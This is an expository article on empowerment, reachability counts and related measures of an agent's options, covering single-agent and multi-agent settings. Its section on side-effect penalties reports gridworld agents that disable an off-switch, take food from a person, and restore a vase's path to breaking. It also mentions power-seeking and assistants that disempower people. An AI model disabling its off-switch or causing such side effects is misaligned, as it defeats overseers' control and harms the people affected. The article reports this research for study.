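# Empowerment and other measures of options and communication channels in multi-agent systems

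## What it means to measure an agent's options

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could change what the agent later observes. An agent is anything that takes in observations and selects actions, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, proposed empowerment in 2005 to answer the question of what an organism or a robot should do when it has no particular task. It is now the best known of several measures of freedom of action. Some of the others count the states an agent can reach or the goals it could attain if it tried, and others count the bits it can send to another agent. Researchers have since also used empowerment and related measures to study how much control people keep when they share a world with AI systems.

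### States, policies and Markov games

The state of a world is a description complete enough to determine the probabilities of everything that happens next. At each time step, an agent takes an action. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that selects this action given the state. The horizon is the number of future time steps over which we measure options or influence.

Worlds with several agents are usually modelled as Markov games. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses one with two players, a human and a robot. Both see the current state s and choose actions simultaneously, a for the human and b for the robot. The world then moves to a new state s′ with known probability P(s′ | s, a, b), which does not depend on how the world reached s. With a single agent, the model is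 a Markov decision process. Fixing the robot's policy and averaging over its actions also gives a Markov decision process, because the robot is then part of the human's environment.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The 2005 proposal treats influence as a kind of communication, and its mathematics comes from the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The basic quantity there is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone observes it:

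H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an even choice among eight outcomes 3 bits, and a coin that always lands heads 0. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Subtracting one from the other gives the mutual information, the number of bits that knowledge of X supplies about Y on average:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

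Now let X be the signal that a sender puts into a channel and Y the signal that comes out. The channel itself is just a table of probabilities, p(y | x). How much information gets through depends on that table, but also on how often the sender uses each signal; someone who transmits the same letter all day conveys nothing, however good the line. Channel capacity takes the best case over all the ways of using the line:

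C = max I(X; Y), over all input distributions p(x)

So mutual information describes a channel together with a habit of using it, and capacity describes the channel alone.

### Empowerment as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it

Designers commonly guide a machine's behavior with a utility function, a formula that scores situations, and have to write a new one for each machine and task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted one function that would work for any body in any environment. They noticed that people seek money, chimpanzees seek rank, and good players of the board game Othello seek "mobility", which means having many available moves. Money, rank and mobility all let their holder do more things later, whatever those things turn out to be. The paper advises an agent that does not yet know what it wants, "everything else being equal, keep your options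 open."

*Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, adds a biological argument. Natural selection gives feedback mainly through death, which seems too sparse a signal to shape behaviour for every situation an animal might meet. A local sense of how much control the animal has could provide the missing feedback. The definition of empowerment does not depend on this hypothesis about evolution.

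Why not simply count the available actions? Because, as the companion paper points out, many actions may have the same result, and one action may have several. An agent with a hundred actions and a single perceivable outcome has no control at all. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has two futures to choose from. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore treat the agent's next n actions as the signal that enters a channel, and its sensor reading after the last of them as the signal that comes out. Empowerment in state s is the capacity of this channel:

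E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′ | s), over all probabilities for the action sequences

The maximum also matters because mutual information is symmetric and can arise without any causal influence. A robot that opens an umbrella whenever it sees clouds produces a strong statistical link between umbrellas and later rain. Calculating a capacity involves setting the actions regardless of the clouds, which removes the link.

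### A worked example on a grid

A robot on a square grid has five actions. It can step in any of the four directions or stay put. A step into a wall leaves it where it was, and every other action works as intended. Its sensor always reports its position correctly. The horizon is two actions.

The robot has 5 × 5 = 25 possible sequences of two actions. In an open field they end in only 13 different cells, because "north, then east" and "east, then north" finish in the same cell and five sequences lead back to the start. In a corridor one cell wide the robot can finish in 5 cells, and in the corner of a large room it can finish in 6.

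*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the field's first years, shows that capacity is simple to calculate when there is no noise. The action sequence then determines the final cell, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final cell. That entropy is largest when every reachable cell is equally likely, and its maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells. The robot's empowerment is therefore log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits in the open, log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits in the corner and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits in the corridor. If the robot chose evenly among its 25 sequences in the open field, the mutual information would be slightly lower, at 3.54 bits, because the robot would end in its starting cell too often.

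With noise a count of reachable states no longer suffices. Suppose that an agent chooses between left and right, and that the choice comes out wrong 10% of the time. Both outcomes remain reachable whatever it does, and a plain count would still give two options, or 1 bit. But an observer who knows the choice is left with some uncertainty about the outcome:

H(Y | X) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

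The entropy of the outcome reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent picks each side half the time, so the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Symmetry gives the best input probabilities here; for less regular channels, an iterative algorithm finds them.

Capacity describes repeated use. An agent that could make the same choice a thousand times could encode a message of about 530 bits with almost no errors, but an agent that acts once still has a one-in-ten chance of the wrong outcome. Capacity also measures how predictably the outcomes differ, not how often the agent gets the one it wants. If the choice came out wrong every time, the capacity would be a full bit, because an agent that understood the fault could ask for left and get right, but an agent that didn't understand it would never get what it wanted.

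### How far ahead to look

The definition does not specify the horizon, and the choice of horizon can change which places score higher. On the grid, the corner and the corridor score the same at a horizon of one step but differ at longer horizons.

| Starting point | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 61 cells, 5.93 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |
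| Long corridor | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 11 cells, 3.46 bits |

A short horizon misses whatever lies just beyond it, while a very long one can give every place in a small world the same score. In a maze of 10 × 10 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits over one step and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits over ten. Salge and colleagues note that over a hundred steps the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would score log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, and empowerment would give the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" and leave the right amount of limitation as an open research question.

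The appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) criticizes empowerment for its arbitrary horizon, which ignores how strongly the agent discounts later rewards. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) introduced a version without a fixed horizon. It uses the state at a random time. At each step, the measurement ends with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so near futures weigh more than distant ones. This accounts for discounting, but someone still has to choose γ, and when a task supplies no discount factor, that choice is about as arbitrary as choosing a horizon.

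### What the agent senses

Klyubin and colleagues observe that whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right depends on where the effects are measured. The same page is visible afterwards, but the reader feels a different hand move. They therefore define an action's effects solely by what the agent itself perceives. Under this definition, a person who makes a neuron fire but never notices any consequence has no control over the neuron, even if a neurosurgeon can watch it fire.

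Empowerment depends on what an agent can sense as well as what it can do. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an otherwise empty grid and calculated the agent's five-step empowerment. If the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment ranged from 5.93 bits far from the box to 7.79 bits near it, where the agent could bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. When the box was fixed in place, it only obstructed the agent, so empowerment near it fell slightly, to 5.86 bits, whether or not the agent could see it.

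Giving an agent more sensing does not always make the measurement more informative to the person taking it. Salge and colleagues find that when the agent's sensor includes a perfect memory of its own past actions, every place again gets the same score. Each action sequence ends in a different sensor reading, so the score is always the logarithm of the number of sequences.

Several recent papers drop the 2005 restriction and measure influence over the underlying state of the world. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does so to capture an agent's true influence, including effects the agent never observes. This makes sense for assessing an agent from outside, but less sense for guiding the agent's own behaviour, since the agent cannot act on differences it does not perceive.

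### Whether the agent may react along the way

In the original, open-loop definition, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without adjusting to new observations. In the closed-loop form, each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far.

Without noise, open-loop and closed-loop empowerment give the same count of final states, because nothing unexpected happens for the agent to react to. With noise, they can differ. For example, suppose a coin toss determines which of two switches opens which of two doors, and the final state is which door is open. An agent that must choose a switch before the toss opens a random door whatever it chooses, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. An agent that sees the coin first can open whichever door it likes, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

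*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives a larger example of the same kind. Its "dangerous" grid is an open square, patterned like a chessboard, joined to a narrow corridor. On cells of one colour only left and right are safe, on the other colour only up and down, and a wrong action sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. An agent that watches its position can cross the square safely. But safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so one that commits to its actions in advance soon loses track of which colour it is standing on. Open-loop empowerment, calculated exactly for sequences of one to six steps, was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent guided by it would retreat to the corridor.

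Gregor and his co-authors also trained agents on ordinary grids where random pushes disturbed each move. In a layout of four rooms, 25 cells on a side, the agent that could react learned to reach about 45.9 distinguishable states (5.5 bits), against 4.7 (2.2 bits) for the agent that could not. These are learned results, not exact capacities, so some of the gap may come from training. Still, they are evidence against a guess by Salge and colleagues in the 2013 survey that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, while requiring far more computation.

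Feedback also complicates the formula. Once actions respond to observations, ordinary mutual information between the two sequences counts traffic in both directions, and the umbrella problem returns. Salge and colleagues credit Philippe Capdepuy, whose doctoral thesis was *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), with the remedy, a quantity called directed information that James Massey had introduced in 1990. In the notation of Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, it adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the newest observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed:

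I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all policies that may react. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use it for the human in their Markov game, with the whole trajectory of states as the output. They show that it is never lower than open-loop empowerment for the final state, because the policies include blind sequences and the trajectory includes the final state.

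Taking the trajectory as the output changes the count even without noise. On the open grid at horizon two, the robot can trace 25 different paths to its 13 cells, so the figure rises from 3.70 to 4.64 bits. The additional 0.94 bits are useful only to someone who cares about the route as well as the destination. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example of two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one allows more control over the path, and suggests using trajectories as a possible fix.

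### What an agent could do and what it does

If the grid robot is in the open field and follows the policy "always stay", its empowerment at horizon two is still 3.70 bits, because it could still reach the same 13 cells. But the mutual information between its actions and its final position is zero, because neither ever varies. Ji and her co-authors use the term "effective empowerment" for the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows, with no maximisation. They trace the distinction to Capdepuy, who spoke of "actualized" empowerment, and criticise modern papers for not always distinguishing the two quantities.

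They illustrate the difference between empowerment and effective empowerment with a hiker on a mountain. Empowerment is highest at the peak, where trails lead off in every direction, so a hiker who seeks high empowerment climbs up and stays there. A hiker with high effective empowerment walks down, taking different trails on different days. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) makes a related point about the formula. It uses the action probabilities that achieve the channel capacity to score a state, but an agent that seeks empowerment does not act according to them.

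Effective empowerment depends partly on how much an agent's actions vary in a given state, so it should not be read as "power in use". A robot that always takes the best route to its one goal scores zero, just like the robot that never moves, because its action in each state is certain. A robot that picks at random among its 25 sequences scores 3.54 bits without pursuing any goal. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* averages effective empowerment over the states an agent meets and proposes it as a proxy for capability, which is more plausible when the agent faces many different tasks and has to act differently for each.

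One practical advantage of effective empowerment is that it can be estimated from a record of behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in any given state it can never exceed empowerment over the same horizon, so it provides a lower bound. A record of varied, well-controlled behaviour therefore proves that an agent has at least that much influence, but an agent with a monotonous record may have had more influence than it used.

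## Counting reachable states and available choices

Without noise, empowerment ranks an agent's positions in the same order as a count of the states it can reach from each. Counting is the older idea, and by 1990 economists had worked out the assumptions needed to measure freedom of choice by the number of options on a menu. Researchers have since counted reachable states to explain why animals flock and to keep machines from doing needless damage.

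### Ranking menus by the number of options

Economists usually rank menus by the best item on them. Gekker and Piggins (2009) describe a weakness of this approach in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, which is that someone who likes steak best would prefer a menu with only steak to a menu of monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad, even though the steak menu offers no choice.

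The right way to rank menus of options depends on the purpose of the ranking. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) illustrates this with a person who prefers item x to item y. If chance will pick the item, the menu {x} is better than {x, y}. If the person will pick, but may have changed their mind by then, {x, y} is better than {x}. If we want to compare only how much freedom the menus offer, we might rank {x, y} above both {x} and {y} and treat {x} and {y} as equal, even though the person prefers x.

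Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu studied comparisons of this last kind. Their 1990 paper, *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposes three axioms:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two menus with a single item offer the same amount of freedom.
- Monotonicity: a menu with two items offers more freedom than either of those items alone.
- Independence: if neither of two menus contains an item, adding that item to both does not change how they rank.

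The ranking must also be transitive, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Together, these seemingly mild assumptions allow only one ranking, which is by the number of items.

The argument starts with menus of equal size. Single-item menus tie by the indifference axiom. Coffee ties with juice, so adding tea to both shows that {tea, coffee} ties with {tea, juice}. Tea ties with water, so adding juice to both shows that {tea, juice} ties with {juice, water}. By transitivity, {tea, coffee} ties with {juice, water}.

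The same result holds for larger menus by induction. Suppose that all menus of n items tie, and let A and B be two menus of n + 1 items. If A and B share an item, removing it from both leaves two menus of n items, which tie. By independence, they still tie when the item is put back. If A and B have no items in common, replace one item of A with an item of B. The new menu shares an item with each of them, so it ties with both, and A and B therefore tie with each other.

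We still need to show that a larger menu always ranks higher. Monotonicity ranks {tea, coffee} above {tea}. Independence preserves this order when we add the same items to both menus, so adding an item to any menu raises its rank. If A has more items than B, then some subset of A has as many items as B and ties with B. Adding the rest of A's items to that subset raises its rank, so A ranks above B.

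### Near-duplicates and worthless options

Independence can give implausible rankings when options resemble each other. Suppose one town has only a train and another only a blue bus. By the indifference axiom, their residents have equal freedom. Now both towns get a red bus. Independence requires another tie, but the town with a train and a bus seems to offer more choice than the town with two buses that differ only in colour. How much choice an option adds depends on which options are already available, and independence rules this out.

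Another objection is that a count includes worthless options, so it ranks ten spoiled meals above nine good ones. Gekker and Piggins report that the economist Amartya Sen, in papers from 1990 to 1993, criticized both monotonicity and the indifference axiom for neglecting what people prefer. Gekker and Piggins think monotonicity is reasonable for ranking how much choice a menu offers, but not for ranking how good the menu is for the person choosing. This distinction answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the count to guide action, because they need to know which menu is better.

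One reply to the problem of the two buses is to count groups of similar options, so that the red and blue buses form one group and the train another. But similarity comes in degrees. Working 40 hours a week is much like working 39, which is much like working 38, and so on down to 20, with no natural place to draw a line between groups. Another reply is to measure the range of the options. This ranks a choice between 20 and 40 hours above a choice among 38, 39 and 40, whereas a count ranks them the other way. But adding 25, 30 and 35 hours to the menu of 20 and 40 doesn't increase its range, so a rule that combines range and number must specify which matters more when they disagree. Pattanaik and Xu themselves addressed diversity in a 2000 paper, as did Martin van Hees in a 2004 paper subtitled "Some Difficulties".

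Replies to the problem of worthless options reintroduce preferences. We could count only the options that somebody might reasonably consider best, or rank menus by their best item and use the count to break ties. The plain count was appealing because it required only the menu, whereas all these replies also require information about how much the options differ or what people might want.

All of these rules also assume that the person who has the menu chooses from it. Gekker and Piggins consider the case where an item is instead selected by chance, with unknown probabilities, and some of the items are unfamiliar. Each unfamiliar item then makes the menu worse for someone who dislikes uncertainty. Using axioms much like those of Pattanaik and Xu, they derive a rule that ranks a menu higher the fewer unfamiliar items it has.

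### Keeping future views open

An animal has no list of its options, but it may be able to predict where its movements would lead. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated agents that choose their movements by counting what they could see afterwards. They call this principle future state maximisation.

The agents are discs on an endless plane. At every time step, each can continue straight ahead at normal, slow or fast speed, or turn 15 degrees left or right. It sees the others through 40 sensors arranged in a circle around it, each covering 9 degrees. A sensor reads 1 if other discs fill more than half of its field and 0 otherwise, so a view is a string of 40 zeros and ones. To choose a move, the agent works through the following steps:

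1. It lists every position it could reach within four time steps, up to 156 for each of the five possible moves.
2. It predicts its view from each position, assuming that all the other agents fly straight on at normal speed.
3. It discards the positions where it would collide with another agent, along with everything that would come after the collision.
4. It counts the distinct views that remain after each of the five moves and picks the move with the most.

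For example, if one move leads to four positions with only two distinct views, and another leads to four positions with four distinct views, the agent chooses the second move. It then repeats the calculation at the next time step.

The agents stay together and fly in the same direction, although no rule in the procedure requires either. In a group of 50, the alignment of their headings averaged about 0.98, where 1 means that all fly in the same direction. This is within 1% of a typical value for flocks of starlings. Collisions were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control.

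The agents seek variety yet form an orderly flock because, from a close, parallel formation, each can change its position relative to many neighbours with a few small moves. An agent far from the others has much the same view whichever way it turns. The count covers only future views, so the flock's present order does not directly affect it.

The result depends on how the agents see and how far ahead they look. With too many sensors, every view is unique, so the count no longer separates good moves from bad ones. The agents can't see enough detail if they have too few. This is the near-duplicate problem again, because the sensors' resolution determines which options count as different. Agents in a group of 50 drifted away more often when they looked fewer than four steps ahead. Groups that started too scattered broke up into smaller flocks.

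Each agent also has to assume something about how the others will move, and the assumption that they fly straight on is only approximately right. Charlesworth and Turner also tried having each agent expect the others to steer towards a certain degree of alignment. They measured the alignment that resulted, used it as the expectation for the next simulation, and repeated this until the expected and measured values agreed. The process settled on the same value whether the initial expectation was above or below it, although flocks broke up when the expected alignment was under about 0.9.

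In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, Matthew Turner (2023) replaced the count with the entropy of the views along all possible future paths, which also depends on how many paths contain each view. The agents again formed flocks, and with other speeds and turning angles they formed rotating groups. Alignment was highest when each agent's predictions about the others included random turns of about 5 to 7 degrees per step, roughly matching the actual variation in the agents' headings. Turner argues that a little randomness makes the predictions more accurate. Random turns broke up the order at around 45 degrees when added to the predictions, but at 12 degrees when added to the agents' actual movements.

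There is also an axiomatic argument for using entropy. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) found that if a measure of how fully an agent occupies its possible futures is additive and has certain other intuitive properties, it must be the entropy of the agent's future paths of actions and states. As with Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, this supports the measure only to the extent that the properties are convincing.

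Maximising empowerment can greatly change how agents behave in a group. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), 125 agents moved at constant speed under a rule that turned each agent towards its neighbours' headings. With this rule alone, they all ended up flying in the same direction. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the overall alignment stayed near zero.

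The agents in the two studies had different sensors, so the results don't show that counting generally brings agents together or that empowerment generally drives them apart. The agents in the empowerment study sensed only their own heading, which they could control less when they were aligned with their neighbours. Charlesworth and Turner's agents sensed one another, so they saw more when others were nearby. Shah and colleagues themselves stress that the choice of sensors matters.

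### Penalising an agent for closing off options

Around the same time, AI researchers were using reachable states to address side effects. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they are unlikely to think of everything the robot might break. So the researchers looked for a general penalty for closing off options.

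Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the task reward a multiple of the difference between the state s that the agent has brought about and a comparison state z, the baseline. They first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x → y) = max E[γᴺ], over all policies

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores 0.90 and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. With γ = 1, the score is the highest probability of ever reaching y that the agent can achieve.

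The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s → z), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But this takes its maximum value after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states in the set S:

d(s, z) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(z → y) − R(s → y), 0), summed over all states y

Suppose there are 100 states, distance doesn't matter (γ = 1), and an action makes 40 of them unreachable. The penalty is 0.40, even if the action makes 40 others reachable for the first time. In that case, a penalty based on the change in the total number of reachable states would be zero. Krakovna and her co-authors make the same criticism of using a drop in empowerment as the penalty, since an agent could destroy a vase and put something else in its place without reducing its empowerment.

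Alexander Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of other reward functions, which they call auxiliary. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a now and afterwards did its best for that function. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing (∅):

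Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

In attainable utility preservation, the agent then maximises its task reward minus λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), where the designer chooses λ. If each auxiliary function rewards a single state and the penalty counts only losses, this method becomes a form of relative reachability.

The auxiliary functions need not include what the designer really wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in a gridworld where the agent might push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out. They take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes along with the ability to pursue others. The penalty can also be too strong. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of further reward, so the scaled penalty for reaching the goal was exactly λ. An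 agent that would earn a reward of 1 for finishing its task therefore never finished it when λ was greater than 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

### Choosing what to compare with

A penalty for lost options needs a baseline. One candidate is the state of the world when the agent started. Another is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The stepwise baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and done nothing at that step. Doing nothing is then the reference policy, the behaviour against which we measure a loss.

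Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a gridworld modelled on a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward for reaching a certain square, and taking the dish on the way does not slow it down. Once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any of the states that contain it, as it could at the start, so it receives a penalty for something the person did. The agent can keep those states reachable by taking the dish off the belt, which deprives the person of food. It did this with both relative reachability and the attainable-utility penalty, whereas an agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

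Comparing with a world where the agent never acted solves this problem, because the person eats the sushi in that world too, but it creates a different one. In another gridworld, a vase on the belt is about to fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for saving it. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so a saved vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. The agent therefore took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

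With the stepwise baseline, the agent pays for each change only once, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo it later. The results for relative reachability with discounting were:

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent takes the dish away | The agent saves the vase |
| Agent never acted | The agent leaves the dish alone | The agent saves the vase, then puts it back |
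| Agent did nothing at the last step | The agent leaves the dish alone | The agent saves the vase |

A comparison that looks at only one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and when it breaks, it breaks in the comparison world as well. Stepwise relative reachability therefore imagines the agent doing nothing from then on, both in the actual state and in the baseline state. In the formula for d, it replaces R(s → y) with a weighted average over the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that would follow:

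(1 − γ) Σ γᵏ R(sₖ → y), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

It does the same for R(z → y), so the future breakage counts against the action that caused it.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in five gridworlds. Their agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state. When the baseline was never acting, it put a rescued vase back on a belt. The version with the stepwise baseline that looked several steps ahead behaved well in all five.

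One of the five had an off-switch that would end the episode unless the agent disabled it. A penalty that counted only losses did not stop the agent from disabling the switch, because staying on increased what it could attain. The full penalty also counts gains, and under it the agent left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

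Doing nothing can also be a harmful standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car would bring no penalty by comparison. Following the road would be a better reference policy here, but they note that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

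These experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and used small gridworlds. In its exact form, relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the basic structure of the earlier penalty but replaces the attainable rewards with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts λ while the agent operates, so the designer no longer has to fix it in advance. The adjustment uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that can limit error rates without detailed assumptions about the data, and it provides guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

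### Being able to reach a state and having a say in it

Both penalties measure what the agent could do later and leave out the options of the person in the sushi restaurant. A good baseline protects that person's meal only because the person would have eaten it if the agent had not acted.

Calculating reachability for the person instead would still not measure their influence over which states they reach. If porters carry a woman through ten rooms, one after another, whatever she says or does, she has ten reachable rooms, an option count of 3.32 bits. In the formula for R with γ = 1, each room scores 1, because her best policy, like every other, gets her there with certainty. If she used to walk through the same rooms as she pleased, relative reachability shows no loss. With discounting, her score would even improve if the porters were fast enough. But her empowerment is zero, because her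 actions make no difference to which room she is in at any given moment.

Counting and empowerment gave the same result on the grid, where only the robot's own moves changed anything. They differ when other agents also change the state and the count includes everything that happens over time. Future state maximisation also counts this way, so an agent with only one available move at every step would still count several distinct views as the others flew past.

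Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that an AI assistant can reduce a person's influence without closing off any state, in which case a measure based on reachability would not change. They therefore compare the person's effective empowerment with its value under a reference policy for the assistant. If the porters let the woman choose between two doors at one point on the route, and always obeyed her, she would still have ten reachable rooms, but her empowerment over that step would rise from 0 to 1 bit.

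## Control when several agents act on the same world

When the porters began to obey the woman at one of the doors, she gained a bit of empowerment without gaining any new ability. Every calculation with more than one agent has this feature. In a two-player Markov game, empowerment requires a channel from the first agent's action a alone to the next state, and to get one we have to average over what the second agent does, using some policy π:

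p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over all actions b

The first agent's empowerment is undefined until someone specifies π, because without π there is no channel. Even a complete description of the world and of the agent's own abilities is not enough to determine it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that erratic behavior by other agents makes the next state harder to predict from the agent's own action, which lowers its empowerment, while regular or submissive agents can leave it high.

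### Two switches and one light

In many stairwells, a switch at the top and a switch at the bottom control the same light. Suppose the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Ann and Ben each set one switch at the same moment and then look at the light.

If Ben leaves his switch down, the light is on exactly when Ann's is up, so she has 1 bit. If he leaves it up, her switch works in reverse, but she still has 1 bit as long as she knows this. If Ben sets his switch by tossing a coin, the light is on half the time whatever Ann does, so she has 0 bits. In general, if Ben's switch is up with probability q, Ann's situation is equivalent to the choice between left and right that comes out wrong with probability q. Her capacity is 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

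| What Ben does | Ann's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Leaves his switch in a known position | 1 bit |
| Puts it up at random 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 bits |
| Tosses a fair coin, but Ann sees his switch before she chooses | 1 bit |
| Sees Ann's switch first and always turns the light off | 0 bits |

A hostile Ben can therefore take away all of Ann's control without knowing anything about her choice. We could define worst-case empowerment as the lowest capacity that any policy of the other agent would leave her, which here is zero. If Ben can see her switch before he acts, he can do this while being fully predictable. In the last row of the table, Ann knows exactly how he will respond to either choice, but knowing this gives her no control.

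The joint capacity is the capacity of the channel from both switches together to the light, as if one controller set them both. It is 1 bit, because the light has only two states. The individual capacities add up to 0 if we calculate each with the other switch random, and to 2 bits if we calculate each with the other switch fixed. In the second case, Ann and Ben can't both use their 1 bit, because we calculated each person's capacity by assuming that the other leaves their switch alone.

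### When each agent maximises its own information

Instead of assuming a policy for Ben, we could suppose that he is also trying to control the light. Let Ann's switch be up with probability p and Ben's with probability q, independently. The light is then on with probability r = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the information each of them conveys to it is:

Ann: H(r) − H(q)

Ben: H(r) − H(p)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Ann chooses p, which affects her information only through H(r), and H(r) is largest when r = 1/2. If Ben's switch is biased towards up or down, only p = 1/2 makes r = 1/2, so she tosses a fair coin. If Ben is already tossing a fair coin, r is 1/2 whatever she does, and her information is zero. The same reasoning applies to Ben.

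The equilibria are therefore the pairs of policies in which at least one agent tosses a fair coin. If Ann does, she gets 1 − H(q), which ranges from 0 to 1 bit, and Ben gets nothing. If both do, neither gets anything.

Game theory alone does not select one of these outcomes. Once Ann is tossing her coin, Ben gets zero from every policy, so he is indifferent between holding his switch still and moving it. The outcome also depends on the order in which they adjust. Suppose both switches start down. If Ann adjusts first, she starts tossing a coin and has the full bit. If they adjust at the same moment, both start tossing coins, and then neither can do better by changing policy alone.

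If the agents act independently, the best equal split of control over the light has each depart from a known position about 12% of the time, which gives each of them 0.21 bits. This split is unstable because either agent would gain by switching to a fair coin. If both can see a clock, they can take turns, with one holding still while the other chooses, and each then gets half a bit on average.

One way to avoid choosing among multiple equilibria is to predict people's behaviour before deciding what a robot should do. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the robot first works out a policy for each person separately, then chooses its own. But this requires an assumption about what each person expects the others to do, which may differ from what the robot expects.

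### What coordination adds

How much more could Ann and Ben do if they acted as a unit? Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), studied this question in a simplified world with a single time step and a known starting state, where both agents see the whole result. They compare the joint capacity with what they call the total capacity, which allows only independent choices:

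Total capacity = max I(A, B; S′), over all p(a) p(b)

Joint capacity = max I(A, B; S′), over all p(a, b)

For the stairwell light, the joint capacity and the total capacity of agents who choose independently are both 1 bit, since one agent can toss a coin while the other keeps still. The two capacities can also differ. Suppose a heavy door opens if two people push it, stays shut if neither does, and opens half the time if only one pushes. A single controller would always have both people do the same thing, for a joint capacity of 1 bit. People who choose independently do best by tossing coins, but they then disagree half the time, which reduces the total capacity to 0.5 bits.

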